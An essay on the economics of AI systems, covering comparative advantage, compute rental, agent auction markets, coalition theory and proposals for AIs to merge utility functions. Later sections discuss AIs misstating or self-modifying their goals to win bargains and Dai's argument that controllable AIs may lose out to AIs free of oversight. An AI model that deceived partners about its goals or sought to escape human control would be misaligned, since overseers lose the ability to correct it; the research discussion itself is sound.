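Both companies gain if they trade at any price between 10 and 50 summaries per proof. At a price of 25, the weak model's company sells 250 summaries for 10 proofs. It ends up with 10 proofs and 250 summaries, compared with 5 and 250 when it worked alone. The other company ends up with 65 proofs and 500 summaries, compared with 50 and 500.

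The gain from comparative advantage depends on being able to trade. *The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems* (2026) simulated two countries and found that they made similar, self-sufficient mixes of goods when isolated. When they could trade, they specialized and met more of their combined demand.

### When hardware can change hands

The example so far assumes that the weak model's ten hours of hardware can run only the weak model, but a chip that runs one model can usually run another. If the strong model runs for all 20 hours, it can write the 750 summaries in 7.5 hours and use the other 12.5 to produce 125 proofs. That is 50 more proofs than the two models produced by specializing.

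The companies can share this larger gain. Suppose the strong model's company rents the other company's ten hours for 30 proofs and 250 summaries.

| Arrangement | Strong model's company | Weak model's company |
|---|---|---|
| No trade | 50 proofs, 500 summaries | 5 proofs, 250 summaries |
| Trade in proofs and summaries | 65 proofs, 500 summaries | 10 proofs, 250 summaries |
| Rental of hardware | 95 proofs, 500 summaries | 30 proofs, 250 summaries |

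Both companies prefer the rental, so the weak model's company has a good reason to switch its own model off. The companies still trade, but the strong model replaces the weak one without absorbing it.

Ricardo's example avoided this outcome because he assumed that workers and capital mostly stayed in their own countries. Computing time moves much more easily.

A 2026 deal between rival AI developers partly resembles the rental. SpaceX, which had acquired Elon Musk's xAI, agreed to provide Anthropic with the entire capacity of its Colossus 1 data center, more than 220,000 chips. *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (Axios, 2026) reports that xAI would keep running on a separate supercomputer, Colossus 2. *Anthropic要跑？* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Anthropic's prospectus, reports that Anthropic was due to pay about $3.1 billion a month from December under this and later agreements.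 *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that such rentals now bring in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, and that Musk has warned that they might be more profitable than developing new AI.

*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other data centers because of delays and mismatched chips. The hardware may therefore have been worth less to xAI than to a company that could use it without connecting it to other data centers, and the quality of the models may not have been the main reason for the deal.

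Either company can also cancel the deal with 90 days' notice after initial terms that end in January and March 2027. *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) quotes Musk as reserving the right to take the computing power back if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. One developer can thus take over another's hardware to run its model without the two coming under common control.

### What keeps a weaker system running

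Now suppose the weak model can write 300 summaries an hour instead of 50. It finishes all 750 in 2.5 hours, which leaves 17.5 hours for the strong model to write 175 proofs. Using both models now produces 50 more proofs than using the strong one alone.

The difference comes from how much hardware each model needs for the same work. The strong model needs half an hour to write 50 summaries, so a weak model that takes an hour over them wastes half an hour of hardware. It would take the strong model three hours to write 300 summaries, so a weak model that writes them in one hour saves two. In general, an hour of the weak model replaces

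weak model's output per hour / strong model's output per hour

hours of the strong one. If hardware can run either model, the weak model is worth running only if this ratio is above 1 for some task that people want done. Comparative advantage is no longer enough. The weak model has to be better at something per unit of scarce hardware.

Small models can often meet this condition because they use less computation per word. They can be useful even if a larger model can do everything they can. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) models a market in which each agent knows beforehand whether it can do a task, and the cheapest capable agent gets the job.

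Suppose a completed task is worth $10. A strong agent costs $2 per attempt and can do 90 percent of tasks. A weak agent costs 20 cents and can do 60 percent, all of which the strong agent can do too. Always using the strong agent yields an average of $7 per task. Giving the weak agent every task it can do, and the strong agent the other 30 percent that are possible, yields

0.6 × $9.80 + 0.3 × $8 = $8.28

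Most of the gain comes from paying 20 cents instead of $2 for the easier tasks. The remaining 20 cents of the gain comes from skipping tasks that neither agent can do.

But the weak model's owner doesn't necessarily benefit. If the weak model's weights are open, the strong model's company can download it and run both. The company can also distill its own model into a smaller one. Comparative advantage and low cost can explain why several kinds of model stay in use, but not why they should have different owners or goals. In Anthropic's multi-agent research system, for example, one company owned both the strong lead agent and the cheaper searchers.

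Developers may also lose the differences that make trade worthwhile. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models how developers choose which capabilities to invest in. Let *a* measure how effectively a developer turns investment into one capability, and *b* how effectively it turns investment into another. If the first developer puts its whole investment *s*₁ into the first capability and the second puts *s*₂ into the other, this can be an equilibrium only if

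(*a*₁ × *b*₂) / (*a*₂ × *b*₁) ≥ (1 + *s*₁)(1 + *s*₂)

The left side measures comparative advantage. If *a* and *b* are 10 and 100 for the first developer and 1 and 50 for the second, the left side is 5. The right side is 4 when each developer invests one unit, so they can specialize completely, but it rises to 9 when each invests two units, so they no longer can. Returns to investment diminish in this model, so the first unit spent on a neglected capability eventually yields more than another unit spent on the developer's specialty. Growing budgets therefore make developers more alike unless the differences in their costs are large and lasting.

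A weak model can also stay in use if its owner controls something that others can't take or copy. Suppose 500 of the 750 summaries concern a hospital's private records, which only the hospital's own weak model may read. Those summaries take the weak model ten hours, so total output falls back to 75 proofs and 750 summaries, even though the hardware could run either model. If the hospital let the strong model read the records, the total would rise to 125 proofs. The hospital could demand a share of the extra 50 proofs, but its own model would no longer be used.

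Some advantages are physical. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that a robot can be in only one place at a time, and describes an agent that pays another to carry out a task because the other's robot is already nearby. A company with better software would still need a robot in the right place.

### Costs, theft and survival

Trade is worthwhile only if the gain exceeds the resources used to arrange it. In the first example, two companies that used the equivalent of more than 20 proofs to negotiate and check each other's work would have done better alone. AI may make contracts cheaper, but the parties still need to know what they can deliver.

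Fradkin and Krishnan tested this by asking six models to predict their success on 93 programming tasks. The models solved 75 to 81 percent of the tasks, but their average predictions ranged from 61 to 93 percent. The models also greatly underestimated how many tokens they would use. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, for instance, predicted about 1,800 tokens per task and used about 56,000.

These errors would be costly in a market. In simulated auctions with bids calculated from its predictions, GPT-5.2 earned 0.6 cents per task, but it would have earned 38.5 cents if it had known which tasks it could do. Telling the models how they had performed on other tasks improved their predictions but not their average earnings. Newer models may predict their own performance better. An owner that runs all the models can also reduce the problem by recording which models do well at which tasks, whereas a buyer in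 an open market may have to rely on the seller's estimate.

A more basic limit is that Ricardo's argument considers only trade and working alone, not theft. If the strong model's company seized the other company's ten hours, it could make 150 proofs along with its usual 500 summaries. That is 85 more proofs than it gets by trading summaries and 55 more than it gets by renting the hardware. Stealing is the better option for the company unless laws, defenses or fear of retaliation outweigh these gains. A mutual gain from trade therefore doesn't protect a weak system from a strong one that can seize its resources.

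Even when trade is voluntary, the weaker side may not earn enough to survive. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that comparative advantage is compatible with human wages too low to buy food. If AI can do any job a person can, competition can push wages down toward the cost of running the AI, which may be far less than the cost of keeping a person alive.

According to *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), once AI can do all work, people can't earn more than the value of the computing power needed to do their jobs. In the original example, the strong model writes some of the summaries itself. If many companies sell the output of such models, competition pushes the price of a summary to a tenth of a proof, because the strong model can write 10 summaries in the time it takes to produce one proof. The 50 summaries the weak model writes in an hour are then worth 5 proofs. The strong model would produce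 10 proofs in an hour on the same hardware, so the weak model's output covers only half the going rent.

A person who writes 50 summaries an hour would also earn the equivalent of 5 proofs an hour. But employing the person doesn't take up chips that could run a stronger model, so Restrepo can expect human wages to stay above zero even though a weak AI model with the same output would disappear.

The stronger side also wouldn't leave whole areas of essential work to the weaker one. If the strong model's hardware supply keeps growing while the weak model is limited to ten hours, having the weak model write all the summaries would cap them at 500. Restrepo notes that in Ricardo's theory, a large enough country makes both goods. If a proof is worth 10 summaries, the weak model produces a third of the total value when each side has ten hours. When the strong side has a thousand hours, the weak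 model's share falls to half a percent, even though its output is unchanged.

Being able to withdraw from trade gives some protection. Restrepo argues that workers as a group can't end up earning less than before AI, because some of them could set up a zone without it and produce as they used to. The argument fails if they need other scarce resources, since the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Epoch AI gives the example of land, which could hold computing hardware instead of crops. Restrepo points out that people who own the land would still collect rent on it. Owning a scarce resource therefore protects both people and AI developers better than having a comparative advantage does.

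### Prices inside one system

Researchers have begun to let AI agents divide work through markets. Whether this counts as trade depends on whose goals the agents serve, because a single owner can also use prices to organize its own agents, as a company might charge its departments for office space.

Harvard's Economy of Minds is of this internal kind. It has 10 to 17 agents, according to *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026). *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the agents in each experiment run on one model with fixed weights. They differ only in their instructions, the size of their bids and how much virtual money they hold.

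At each step of a task, the agents whose instructions fit the situation enter an auction. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. Suppose a planner wins with a bid of 2, then an executor wins with a bid of 5 and completes the task for a reward of 10. The planner receives the executor's 5, for a profit of 3, and the executor keeps a profit of 5. The planner gets a share of the reward because its work made the next step worth bidding for.

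All agents also pay a regular rent. The system deletes those that go into debt, and it creates new agents by revising the instructions of both rich and bankrupt ones.

The groups averaged 52.5 percent on questions about company finances, with each specialist limited to one of four tools. A single agent with all four scored 45 percent. The groups' average fell to 48 percent without the auction and to 26 percent without the new agents made by revising failed ones. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from revising and selecting instructions, with less from the auction.

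On mathematics, one group averaged 43.9 percent accuracy, below the 51.9 percent of a single agent using the same model. In the group's best run, accuracy rose from 15.9 to 57 percent. John reports that the researchers still plan to compare groups with single models that have the same computing budget.

Qi and colleagues also added a generalist with all the tools to the finance group. Its descendants multiplied briefly, but then only one generalist was left, while two kinds of specialist grew to between five and eight agents each. This suggests that narrow instructions can beat broad ones even when the model is the same. It doesn't show that separate systems resist takeover by a stronger one, since no agent had a stronger model than the others.

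The agents in Economy of Minds had no goals of their own that the money could serve. They couldn't leave or choose their bids, which the system fixed when it introduced them. Once training ended, the payments stopped and the bids were used only to decide which agent acted next. The paper therefore shows how one owner might coordinate many specialists, which is closer to a merger than to trade.

### Agents that bid for profit

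In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained each agent to bid for its own profit. A small neural network in each agent learned how much to bid, while the language model that did the work stayed fixed. In one test, agents with access to different document collections sold their findings to an agent that wrote the final answer. All of them used the same cheap model.

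| System | Success rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with the cheap model | 48.4% | 0.035 cents |
| Market of agents with the cheap model | 73.4% | 0.102 cents |
| One agent with a stronger model | 78.8% | 1.06 cents |

The market achieved 82 percent of the improvement that the stronger model offered, at about a tenth of that model's cost. This supports the idea that weaker systems can stay in use by being cheap. However, the market cost three times as much as a single cheap agent, and its agents had learned to bid through many practice tasks, so exchange may not explain the whole gain.

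Competition among exact copies eliminated the profit. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If two identical agents both value a job at 10 cents, the winner pays 10 cents and earns nothing, whereas it would earn 2 cents if the runner-up valued the job at 8. An owner therefore has no reason to enter another copy of its agent, and has a strong reason to keep rivals from copying it.

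A lack of competitors also caused problems. In a simulated translation market, the cheapest way to translate French into English was through Spanish. When only one agent could buy the Spanish text, it offered almost nothing, so the agent translating French into Spanish couldn't cover its costs and dropped out. This hurt the agents earlier in the chain, which had lost a buyer. With four competing agents at each step, the market worked under every bidding method the researchers tried.

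In *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026) show that these auctions lose less value to strategic bidding when several agents could do a job nearly as well as the best one. They expect such close competitors to be common because developers often distill their best models into cheaper ones. Distillation would then make the market more efficient while reducing what the owner of the best model can charge.

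These agents had separate objectives, but the researchers created them all and could change or remove any of them. The experiments therefore test how self-interested agents share work, but not whether independent owners would keep their agents separate.

### Agents for different people

Tomašev and colleagues propose markets in which agents act for different users and organizations. In one example, two people's assistants want to book the same holiday accommodation. One gives way in return for virtual currency, which it can spend on another request that matters more to its user. Tomašev and colleagues also recommend limiting how far trouble in the agents' market can spread to the human economy. They cite the 2010 "flash crash", in which trading programs probably helped cause a sudden collapse in share prices. The paper is a design proposal and reports no experiment of its own.

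*Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a Microsoft study by Bansal, Hua and colleagues, simulated a market of this kind, in which some agents shopped for imaginary customers and others sold for imaginary restaurants and contractors. The best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but only when searches returned ideal results, and they did much worse in larger markets. All the models tended to accept the first offer, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better product. Evidently, buyers don't always find the right seller even when communication is easy.

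In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic gave agents for 69 employees a budget of $100 each and let them trade the employees' real belongings without further human input. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In the market whose deals the employees carried out, all the agents ran on the same model, but each bargained for a different person.

In two of four parallel markets, Anthropic randomly gave some employees a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and others the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. Across all four markets, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku on average when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Yet the employees rated deals made by the two models as equally fair.

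People with weaker agents could still trade, as one would expect from Ricardo's argument, but on worse terms. They kept their belongings unless their agents agreed to sell, so the stronger agents could gain only by bargaining. The experiment didn't test whether stronger agents would replace weaker ones, because the agents traded snowboards and ping-pong balls rather than their own work, and no one had to pay for an agent's hardware out of what it earned.

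## When joint gains hold a union together

A group that produces more together than its members could separately still has to divide the product. Two hunters who catch more together, for instance, will part if the stronger one keeps too much of the catch. Two partners with a surplus can always find a division that leaves both better off than they would be alone, but a larger group may have no division that keeps everyone, because some members could do better by leaving together.

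### Superadditivity and the core

Game theorists study this problem by writing down what each possible group could produce alone. A game is superadditive if joining never lowers the total. For any two groups *S* and *T* without common members,

output of *S* and *T* together ≥ output of *S* + output of *T*

The core is the set of ways to divide a group's joint output that give every subgroup at least what it could produce by itself, so no subgroup can do better by leaving.

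Suppose one AI system alone makes 1, two identical systems make 3 together, and three make 5. An equal split of the 5 gives each system 1.67. Any two of them then have 3.33, which is more than they could make as a pair, so no system has a reason to leave. Unequal splits are also stable as long as no system takes more than 2, since that would leave the other two with less than 3.

If all three make only 4, joining still never lowers the total, since a pair and a single system working separately also make 4. But with an equal split, any two systems get only 2.67, less than the 3 they could make as a pair. No other split solves this, because each of the three possible pairs must get at least 3. Those amounts add up to at least 9 and count every system twice, so the total would have to be at least 4.5.

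| Output of all three | Extra output compared with a pair and a single system | Output per member | Is any split stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.67 | yes |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | yes, only the equal one |
| 4.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | no |
| 4 | 0 | 1.33 | no |

At 4, a pair can leave without any loss. At 4.2, the full union is the most productive arrangement but still has no stable split.

If the systems are identical, a stable split of the output exists when no smaller group has a higher output per member than the full group. Otherwise, the members who receive the least can form such a group and do better. If AI systems coordinate so well that output per member keeps rising as the group grows, as Imas and colleagues think possible, a stable split exists at every size. One also exists with constant returns, but members then lose nothing by leaving.

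### Contracts that hold an unstable union together

Partners that differ can face the same problem. In 1981, Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen imagined a laundry harmed by smoke from two factories. Total profits are highest if the laundry pays both factories to close. Coase's *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core* sets out their figures and estimates what the firms would earn if they kept switching between two-party deals.

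| Arrangement | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm operates independently | $3,000 | $8,000 | $24,000 | $35,000 |
| Endless switching between two-party deals | $4,333 | $9,333 | $25,333 | $39,000 |
| C pays A and B to close | $4,750 | $9,750 | $25,500 | $40,000 |

B and C together get $35,250 from the three-way deal but could make $36,000 by dropping A. A would then have a reason to lure one of them away, and so on. Aivazian and Callen concluded that the firms would renegotiate forever.

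Coase accepted the arithmetic but rejected the conclusion. All three firms earn more from the three-way deal than from endless switching, so they would sign a contract with penalties for breaking it. A and B might each owe C $10,000 per period for reopening the deal, while C might owe $20,000 per period to any firm it left out of a two-party deal. No firm would break the contract if that meant giving up $20,000 for a share of $750.

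If the core is empty, something other than the division of the gains has to keep the union together. A penalty clause can do this if somebody enforces it, so the union will not necessarily break up, and its members do not necessarily have to merge.

### Reaching a union in steps

Members must also agree to such a contract in the first place. Take the three systems that make 4.2 together, and suppose each expects 1.5 from joining a pair. A system that proposes a union of all three must offer the other two 1.5 each, which leaves it 1.2, but it can keep 1.5 by proposing a pair. If deals are permanent, two systems will probably join and leave the third out.

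Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, a survey of this research, explain how renegotiation can change the result. Once two systems have a contract that neither can leave without the other's consent, the third can't tempt one of them away. The third system can make only 1 alone, so the pair can offer it 1.1 and keep 3.1. All three gain, and the full union forms in two steps. Seidmann and Winter (1998), in *A Theory of Gradual Coalition Formation*, likewise found that a full union can't form in one step when the core is empty, but that renegotiation always leads to a full union if members can reverse their earlier actions.

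Whether the full union forms also depends on how much of the gain the initiator keeps. Suppose one system chooses its partners, divides part of the gain equally among all members, including itself, and keeps the rest. If the full union's total is 4.2, the gain over working alone is 1.2 for three systems and 1 for two. If the initiator must divide the whole gain, it gets 0.4 from the full union and 0.5 from a pair, so it chooses the pair. If it must divide only half, it gets 0.8 from the full union and 0.75 from a pair, so it chooses the full union.

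### When outsiders are affected

What a group can make often depends on what everyone else does, but the core assumes it doesn't. Suppose three AI developers can pay for security research that protects all of them, with payoffs from one of Ray and Vohra's examples. Each gets 12 if all three contribute and 6 if none does. If one stays out, it gets 16 and the two contributors get 7 each. The contributors would rather continue than stop, so the third can benefit from their research without paying for it.

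If agreements last for one period, the contributors may respond to a developer leaving by stopping too, and all three may then start again. A developer gets 16 and then 6 if it leaves, or 12 in each period if it stays, so a patient developer stays. But if the outsider's payoff is 19, leaving brings 25 over two periods instead of 24. In the model, the union then keeps forming and collapsing, and the developers average 9.67 instead of 12.

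Contracts that need everyone's consent to change are more reliable, but they don't always lead to an efficient outcome. Hyndman and Ray (2007), in *Coalition Formation with Binding Agreements*, proved that they eventually do if groups don't affect outsiders. If groups do affect outsiders, bargaining among four parties can stay inefficient permanently. Montero (2022), in *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities*, found that the outcome can be inefficient even if any set of groups would profit from merging.

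Unions can also form without any joint gain. Suppose three firms earn 6 each when separate, while any two that become partners earn 5 each and leave the third with nothing. Ray and Vohra describe a model in which firms form these harmful partnerships anyway, because the outsider will pay them to break up and they can then form another partnership.

### Merging utility functions

In *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008) suggested that two AIs with different goals could unite by building a third that maximizes a weighted average of their utility functions, then giving it everything they own. This differs from merging model weights, which combines skills instead of goals. Dai's later argument about economies of scale relied instead on copies that share one loyalty.

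Suppose A and B each control 50 units of resources and spend 10 of them guarding against the other. Each measures success by the square root of the resources that go to its goal, so returns diminish. Together they have 100 units and no need for guards. If the merged agent spends *x* units on A's goal and *y* on B's, it maximizes

*w* × √*x* + (1 − *w*) × √*y*

where *w* is the weight on A's goal. The best division satisfies

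*x*/*y* = (*w*/(1 − *w*))²

With equal weights, each goal gets 50 units instead of the 40 it would get without a merger. With a weight of 0.6 on A's goal, A's goal gets 69 units and B's gets 31. B would refuse, since 31 is less than 40. Both gain if the weight on A's goal is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

The two sides bargain over the choice within this range. Under one standard rule, the Nash bargaining solution, they choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains in utility over having no deal. Here that gives equal weights. If A were harder to attack, so that it could keep 50 units without a deal while B could keep only 30, the same rule would give A about 60 units, or a weight of about 0.55. The merged agent's goals therefore depend on each side's bargaining power before the merger.

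After that, the merged agent saves the 20 units that two AIs with a contract would use on guards, and it never has to renegotiate. If someone discovers a new mineral deposit, the contracting AIs have to bargain over it, and either may hold up the work to get a larger share. The merged agent applies the weights it already has to the deposit.

Companies that merge still have to monitor employees whose aims differ from the owners'. Dai argued that AIs merging into a new agent would only have to check it once, while building it, and that a society of AIs might therefore merge voluntarily into a singleton.

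The weighted sum doesn't remove the problem of the three systems, because before any merger, two of them may still do better by merging without the third. Dai later turned to cooperative game theory, which studies the core, because each AI needs enough incentive to take part.

### Proving what an agent wants

An AI that hands over its resources needs to know what the new agent will do with them. Tim Freeman suggested that the two AIs, A and B, watch a factory build a machine that runs code they have agreed on. To make the handover safe, they can program the machine so that if B fails to transfer its resources, the machine acts exactly as A would, and if A fails to, it acts exactly as B would.

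The method works best if the goal is explicit in the code. A neural network's goals are somewhere in its weights, and two AIs could read every weight without learning what either of them wants. If they could isolate the parts that encode their goals, they could train a new network on a weighted average of those parts' outputs. Dai suspects that AIs with separable goals would have an advantage because only they could merge.

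AIs also have a motive to misstate their goals. Utility has no natural unit, so A could report that resources matter twice as much to it as they really do. With equal weights, the merged agent would then give A's goal 80 units and B's only 20. B would refuse if it foresaw this result, but it can't predict every future decision.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, points out that an AI could change itself to make the lie true. One that claims it would be furious without a larger share could build a successor that really would be, and an inspection would confirm the claim. A possible remedy is to base the merger on records of how each AI was trained instead of on its present goals. Ngo doubts this would be enough, because an AI may be about as good at hiding its goals as an equally intelligent partner is at discovering them.

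### Differing beliefs

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports having a shared agent maximize a weighted sum of the parties' utilities. As *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* explains, if the parties agree about how likely each outcome is, an agent with suitable fixed weights will choose a policy that can't be changed to help one party without hurting another. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) shows that fixed weights are no longer suitable when the parties' beliefs differ.

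Suppose A is 90 percent sure that next year will be wet, and B is 90 percent sure that it will be dry. Equal weights give each goal 50 units whatever the weather. Both would prefer a bet that gives A's goal 80 units and B's goal 20 in a wet year, and the reverse in a dry one. Each then expects 74 units by its own estimate.

To capture such gains, the merged agent has to multiply each party's weight by the probability that party gave to what happened. After a wet year, equal weights become 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. With the square-root utilities, B's goal then gets about 1 unit out of 100. B accepted this risk in advance because it thought a wet year was unlikely, but if B still existed, it would now have a strong reason to back out.

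### Giving up the option to leave

A merger prevents B from backing out, which makes the union stronger but also more dangerous. If the builders got the goals wrong, no member remains to object or withdraw, whereas a member with a contract can still stop cooperating and pay the penalty.

Human oversight may also prevent a merger. In *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai argues that an AI that people can shut down or modify seemingly couldn't merge with one they can't, because the second AI would be placing its resources under the control of the first one's overseers. Dai worries that controllable AIs would then lose to AIs that are free to merge.

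The same essay criticizes Robin Hanson's hope that people could live safely among far more capable machines if the machines used the same laws to keep peace among themselves and protect people's property. Merged AIs would not need laws to keep the peace. But this objection depends on merging being easy, and AIs that can't verify each other's goals would still need something like law.

### Coalitional agency

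Ngo has proposed an alternative in which the members of a union keep separate goals and influence within it. *Coalitional agency* describes an agent as a coalition of subagents that bargain. Its examples include a person who respects the wishes of younger selves, and the United States, which formed as a coalition of states and has since balanced their rights against central power. By the definition of merger used here, this is a partial union because it has one decision procedure but several sets of goals.

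Ngo's main objection to the weighted sum involves two agents, Alice and Bob, who each value every additional cake as much as the last. If the merged agent gives more weight to one's cakes, the other gets none. If the weights are equal, the merged agent is indifferent to who gets the cakes, so the slightest difference in cost could lead it to give them all to one agent.

Ngo proposes that the two agree on a procedure that rewards honesty and protects both sides in situations they haven't foreseen. In the simplest example, one cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. A more elaborate coalition might decide what to believe with a prediction market, which subagent's plan to follow with auctions, and what to value with votes.

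Critics replied that Alice and Bob might be happy with the weighted sum. Suppose their resources can make 12 cakes of whichever kind is cheaper that year, or 10 of the other, and each kind is cheaper half the time. If they always divide the resources equally, each gets 5.5 cakes a year on average. An agent that makes only the cheaper kind gives each of them 12 cakes half the time, or 6 a year on average. With diminishing returns, a weighted sum would usually give some cake to both anyway.

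Another reply was that any procedure other than maximizing a weighted sum leaves some mutual gain unused, so rational agents would replace it. Ngo thinks this loss is worth accepting. A married couple could avoid all inconsistent decisions by making one partner a dictator who promised to consider the other's wishes, but the other partner would be unwise to agree. When nobody can guarantee such a promise, each side may prefer to keep some power even if this causes waste.

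It is also unclear whether the same theory applies at every scale, from the parts of one mind to whole countries, as Ngo hopes. One critic pointed out that the parts of an animal live or die together, while the members of a community can succeed separately. Mitochondria are like the parts of an animal in this respect, and mycorrhizal fungi are like the members of a community.

The proposal is still a sketch. Ngo acknowledges that nothing outside the agent enforces bargains between its subagents, and suggests that an agent might keep its past promises so that its future selves will keep its present ones. It is unclear whether that would be enough. A reader cited the Persian and Roman empires as examples of successful coalitions because they tolerated local religions and customs, but added that this tolerance extended to communities that surrendered.

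### When other arrangements capture the same gain

Merger is one of several ways to bind partners that gain from acting together.

| Arrangement | What the members give up | When it can capture as much as a merger |
|---|---|---|
| Binding contract | Freedom to break specified promises without paying a penalty | The members can foresee the important situations, and someone can detect and punish breaches cheaply |
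| Joint venture | Control of the resources they put into one project | The gain comes from a project that they can separate from their other activities |
| Federation | Control over certain shared decisions | The gain comes from those decisions, and the members' other choices barely affect one another |

The factories and the laundry need only a contract, since anyone can see whether a factory has reopened. The ten hospitals that train a model together need a joint venture but can disagree about everything else. Countries that want a common defense could form a federation and keep their own schools. Merger has the clearest advantage when the members' decisions constantly affect one another in ways nobody can list in advance, and when breaches are hard to see. Even then, the members must be able to verify the merged agent's goals.

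Researchers are already designing temporary unions for AI agents with different owners. *Internet of Agentic AI* (Yang and Zhu, 2026) proposes a network in which an agent with a task recruits others with skills it lacks. A hospital's agent, for example, might recruit an imaging center's agent to interpret a scan. The group forms only if the reward can cover every member's costs, and it dissolves when the task is done. But Yang and Zhu analyze one task at a time and assume that an agent outside the group earns nothing. This rules out what broke up the union of three systems, where two members had a better offer elsewhere.

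The technology that would make merger safe could also strengthen contracts. Game theorists showed in the 1980s that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate even in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. For example, a program can cooperate if its partner's code is identical to its own and defect otherwise. If both players use this program, neither gains by switching to one that defects, because the other's program would then defect too, so they can cooperate without a court to enforce the agreement.

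Dai conjectured that secure merger and knowledge of each other's code make the same kinds of cooperation possible. If so, AIs that can prove what code they run could get the benefits of a merger while keeping their machines and resources separate. They would still need a contract that covers circumstances they can't foresee. They could promise to follow a common decision procedure whatever happens, but if that procedure covered every decision and allowed no exit, the contract would amount to a merger.
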